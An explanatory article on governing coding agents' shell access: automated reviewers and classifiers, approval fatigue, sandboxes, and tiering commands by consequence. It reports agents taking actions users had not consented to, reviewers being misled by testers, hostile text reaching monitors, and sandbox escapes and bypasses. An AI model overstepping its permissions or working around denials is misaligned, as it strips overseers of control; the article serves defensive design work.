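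Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer receives tool output and can make read-only checks. This gives it more context, but also means hostile text can reach it. If it denies a request, Codex tells the main agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, though the reviewer may refuse it again.

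Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the flow with a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent then found a safer route in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. In manual mode, each of the 720 actions would have interrupted someone.

### Tired reviewers and an automatic one

People who have to approve many routine requests tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Most of the evidence on how it affects coding agents comes from Anthropic and concerns its own product. Anthropic published this evidence while making auto mode the default.

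Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

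The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a typical tester to the classifier would therefore have improved the result by about half a percentage point.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but its size may not carry over to other settings. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer on a live system. The commands were also obviously dangerous, and the classifier may do worse on subtler ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the comparison covers only how often dangerous ones were approved.

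For the March post, Anthropic tested the classifier on harder cases: 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, taken from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it later. The full system let 17% of them through. With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents.

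In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Better knowledge of shell commands would not fix this kind of error.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions could be very different.

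Users chose their own mode, which makes this comparison weaker than the experiment. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns auto mode off and checks each call by hand when he works on production systems. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because the work is riskier. Suppose serious harm occurs in 15% of flagged sessions that touch production systems and in 1% of the others, whatever the mode. If 38% of flagged manual sessions and 10% of flagged auto sessions touch production, serious harm would occur in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto sessions, even though the mode has no effect.

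Vorwerck also reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce the same figure. If each call had a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, about 10% of 26-call sessions would include at least one, even if the agent never did anything dangerous.

OpenAI reports similar figures for its reviewer, which approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and refused 90.3% of the invented cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers managed to mislead the reviewer, and don't expect such systems to provide guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

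### Which commands leave results

These arrangements differ in how much an operator can learn from them. A denied command leaves no outcome, so the record of outcomes covers only the commands that a person or model approved.

When people approve 97% of requests, the missing results from the other 3% can barely change the measured success rate. They matter much more for measuring harm, because a record without harm may only mean that reviewers stopped the dangerous commands. Inattentive reviewers leave a fuller record because they let those commands run.

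A classifier consistently refuses the same kinds of command, so those kinds may never appear in the record. It also blocks harmless commands along with dangerous ones. If ten of 10,000 commands are dangerous, and the classifier performs as it did in Anthropic's March tests, it will block about eight dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones. None of the 48 will have run, so there will be no outcomes to show which were dangerous. Users can approve some blocked commands afterwards, but they will choose the ones that look safest to them.

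An operator can learn more about false alarms by giving the classifier commands that have already run. Their results are known, so the operator can count how many useful ones the classifier would have stopped. This works only for kinds of command that the operator once allowed.

A sandbox gives the fullest record at a given level of risk. In OpenAI's snapshot, 9,993 of 10,000 actions could go ahead, and most did so without anyone's approval decisions affecting the sample. The results show how well sandboxed commands work, but they are weak evidence about commands that need the network or a live database.

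### Dividing the shell by consequence

The operator in the running example can group shell commands by what they can do, then give each group its own way of gathering evidence and its own rule.

| Part of the shell | Examples | How to gather evidence | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Listing files, searching text | Forced trials | Allow where no secrets are within reach |
| Reversible changes inside a project | Building software, running tests | Forced trials, then a production budget | Allow on a copy that the operator can restore |
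| Irreversible or outward-facing, with limited harm | Posting a comment, publishing a minor update | Proposals and records of human use | A person approves each command |
| Irreversible or outward-facing, with severe harm | Erasing a live database, releasing customers' data | Indirect evidence only | Lasting ban |

Forced trials suit read-only commands because they use few resources and can show whether the shell adds anything to the file tools the agent already has. But a command that appears only to read may do more. For example, the settings stored with a project can make a routine status check run a program that someone else chose. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) therefore counts a status check as read-only only under several conditions, including that no option points it to different settings and that the command does not also change folders. Reading alone can also do harm, since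 a command that prints a password copies it into the agent's transcript. The operator should therefore keep passwords where the agent's account cannot read them.

Changes inside a project are the best use for a production budget, because the worst outcome can be a single failed task. But a command that stays inside the project folder can still be irreversible. *Sema Code* (2026) describes software for building coding agents. The software has separate permission rules for file edits and shell commands because its edits can be undone within a session, while its shell commands may not be reversible. One common command resets a project to its last saved version and discards any later work. Claude Code checks for unsaved work before such a command and passes the result to the classifier. An operator can also copy the whole project before each task. After a successful sandbox trial, the agent can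 use these commands on a few real tasks within the 5% loss limit described earlier, as long as nothing leaves the copy until the checks pass.

For irreversible or outward-facing commands, the operator should start with commands that the agent proposes but nobody runs, and with records of how engineers do the same work. If the possible harm is limited, the next stage is approval by a person. In the tester study, people caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking less often is not enough. The request should also state what will change and who will be affected, and the reviewer should be someone responsible for the system. Users are more willing to reject plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to decisions they can understand, but nobody has shown that this would work for shell commands.

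A lasting ban is appropriate for commands that could do severe and irreparable harm. The operator should enforce it by removing the means of harm, as described earlier, because a list of forbidden commands would not block a Python script that does the same thing.

The value of the split depends on which commands produce the extra completed tasks. In the earlier example, an agent that could use the shell chose it for 2,000 tasks a month and completed 300 more tasks as a result. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 tasks need only read-only commands, and the shell raises their completion rate by 5 percentage points, adding 30 completed tasks. Another 1,200 need reversible changes and gain 20 points, adding 240, and the remaining 200 need an irreversible or outward-facing command and gain 15 points, adding 30. By allowing only the first two groups, the operator gets 270 of the 300 extra tasks without permitting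 any command that could do lasting damage.

These figures are invented, and an agent used mainly to deploy software would have a very different mix. The operator can estimate the real mix from a sandbox trial by sorting each task by the most consequential command it needed. Dividing the shell also means that each part needs enough trials of its own.

### Commands whose effects nobody knows beforehand

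The split works only if someone can tell which part a command belongs to before it runs, and often they can't. For example, the effect of a command that deletes everything under a folder named by a variable depends on what the variable holds at that moment. If the variable is empty, the command may start deleting from the top of the file system. A script downloaded from the internet could do anything. No checker can solve this in general, because no program can work out in advance what every other program will do.

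A strict command checker can at least detect commands it cannot parse. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* proposes that a command should run without approval only if the checker parses every character exactly as every supported shell would. The paper acknowledges that its own software does not yet meet this standard. Even a checker that met it would not analyse code inside a Python command, so the operator would need another safeguard for such code.

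Sometimes the agent can resolve a block by rewriting the command. By default, Claude Code blocks a forced deletion that depends on a variable whose value the classifier cannot find in the conversation. The block clears if the agent looks up the value and writes out the exact folder. A reviewer can then see what would be deleted and judge whether that is acceptable.

When a command can't be rewritten, the operator can limit what it can reach. Inside a disposable copy of a project, with no network connection and no passwords, even an unreadable script can damage only the copy. The command then counts as a reversible change because of where it runs, whatever its text. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker defends this general approach, arguing that strict limits outside the agent hold no matter what the model outputs or what hostile text it receives. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services,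 which sells software of this kind, though his argument doesn't depend on its product.

The operator can also postpone the decision until the command's effects are visible. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system in which blocking a command rolls back its changes. Such a system can give the operator a record of what the refused command did, which an ordinary denial cannot. But it can only restore what it controls, so it cannot take back an email or a copy of a customer's file that has reached another company.

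A sandbox contains an agent only as well as it is enforced, as the escapes from evaluation sandboxes in 2026 showed. Ordinary settings can also weaken containment. By default, Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule can let that retry run without human approval. The operator has to turn on a stricter setting to prevent this. An unknown command that needs to run outside the sandbox belongs with the irreversible commands until someone shows that it is reversible.

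### For and against a total ban

These controls can all fail, which is the main argument for forbidding the shell altogether. With a total ban, nobody has to interpret commands or maintain a list of exceptions. The operator removes the tool and can check that it is gone. The operator also has to remove other tools that can do the same things, such as a Python tool, but that is much easier than predicting the effects of every command.

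Banning the shell may also hurt performance less than people expect. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on 45 tasks with different sets of tools. Without the shell, the number of tasks the model passed was within one of the control runs. It did equally well with the shell but no file-editing tools. A capable model can apparently make up for the loss of either, so the value of the shell depends on what other tools the agent has. With only 45 tasks, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 10 percentage points, and the result may not hold for work such as deployment.

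The main argument against a ban is that it may lead people to remove the protection entirely, so a looser rule that they leave on may protect them more. Trębacz and colleagues report that frequent restrictions push users towards Codex's Full Access mode, which has no sandbox. At Anthropic's last count, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks.

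This evidence concerns repeated prompts and doesn't measure how users respond to a ban. A prompt interrupts someone who can turn it off. On a company's servers, the operator can disable the bypass mode, and customers have no settings to change. On a developer's own laptop, the same ban may lead the developer to switch to an unrestricted agent.

The operator in the running example controls the servers, so a total ban is a reasonable place to start. The operator should first relax it for read-only and reversible commands inside disposable copies, where mistakes do little harm and every command produces a result. An organisation whose developers run agents on their own machines has less reason to start with a total ban, and should probably offer the developers a working sandbox before it forbids anything else.
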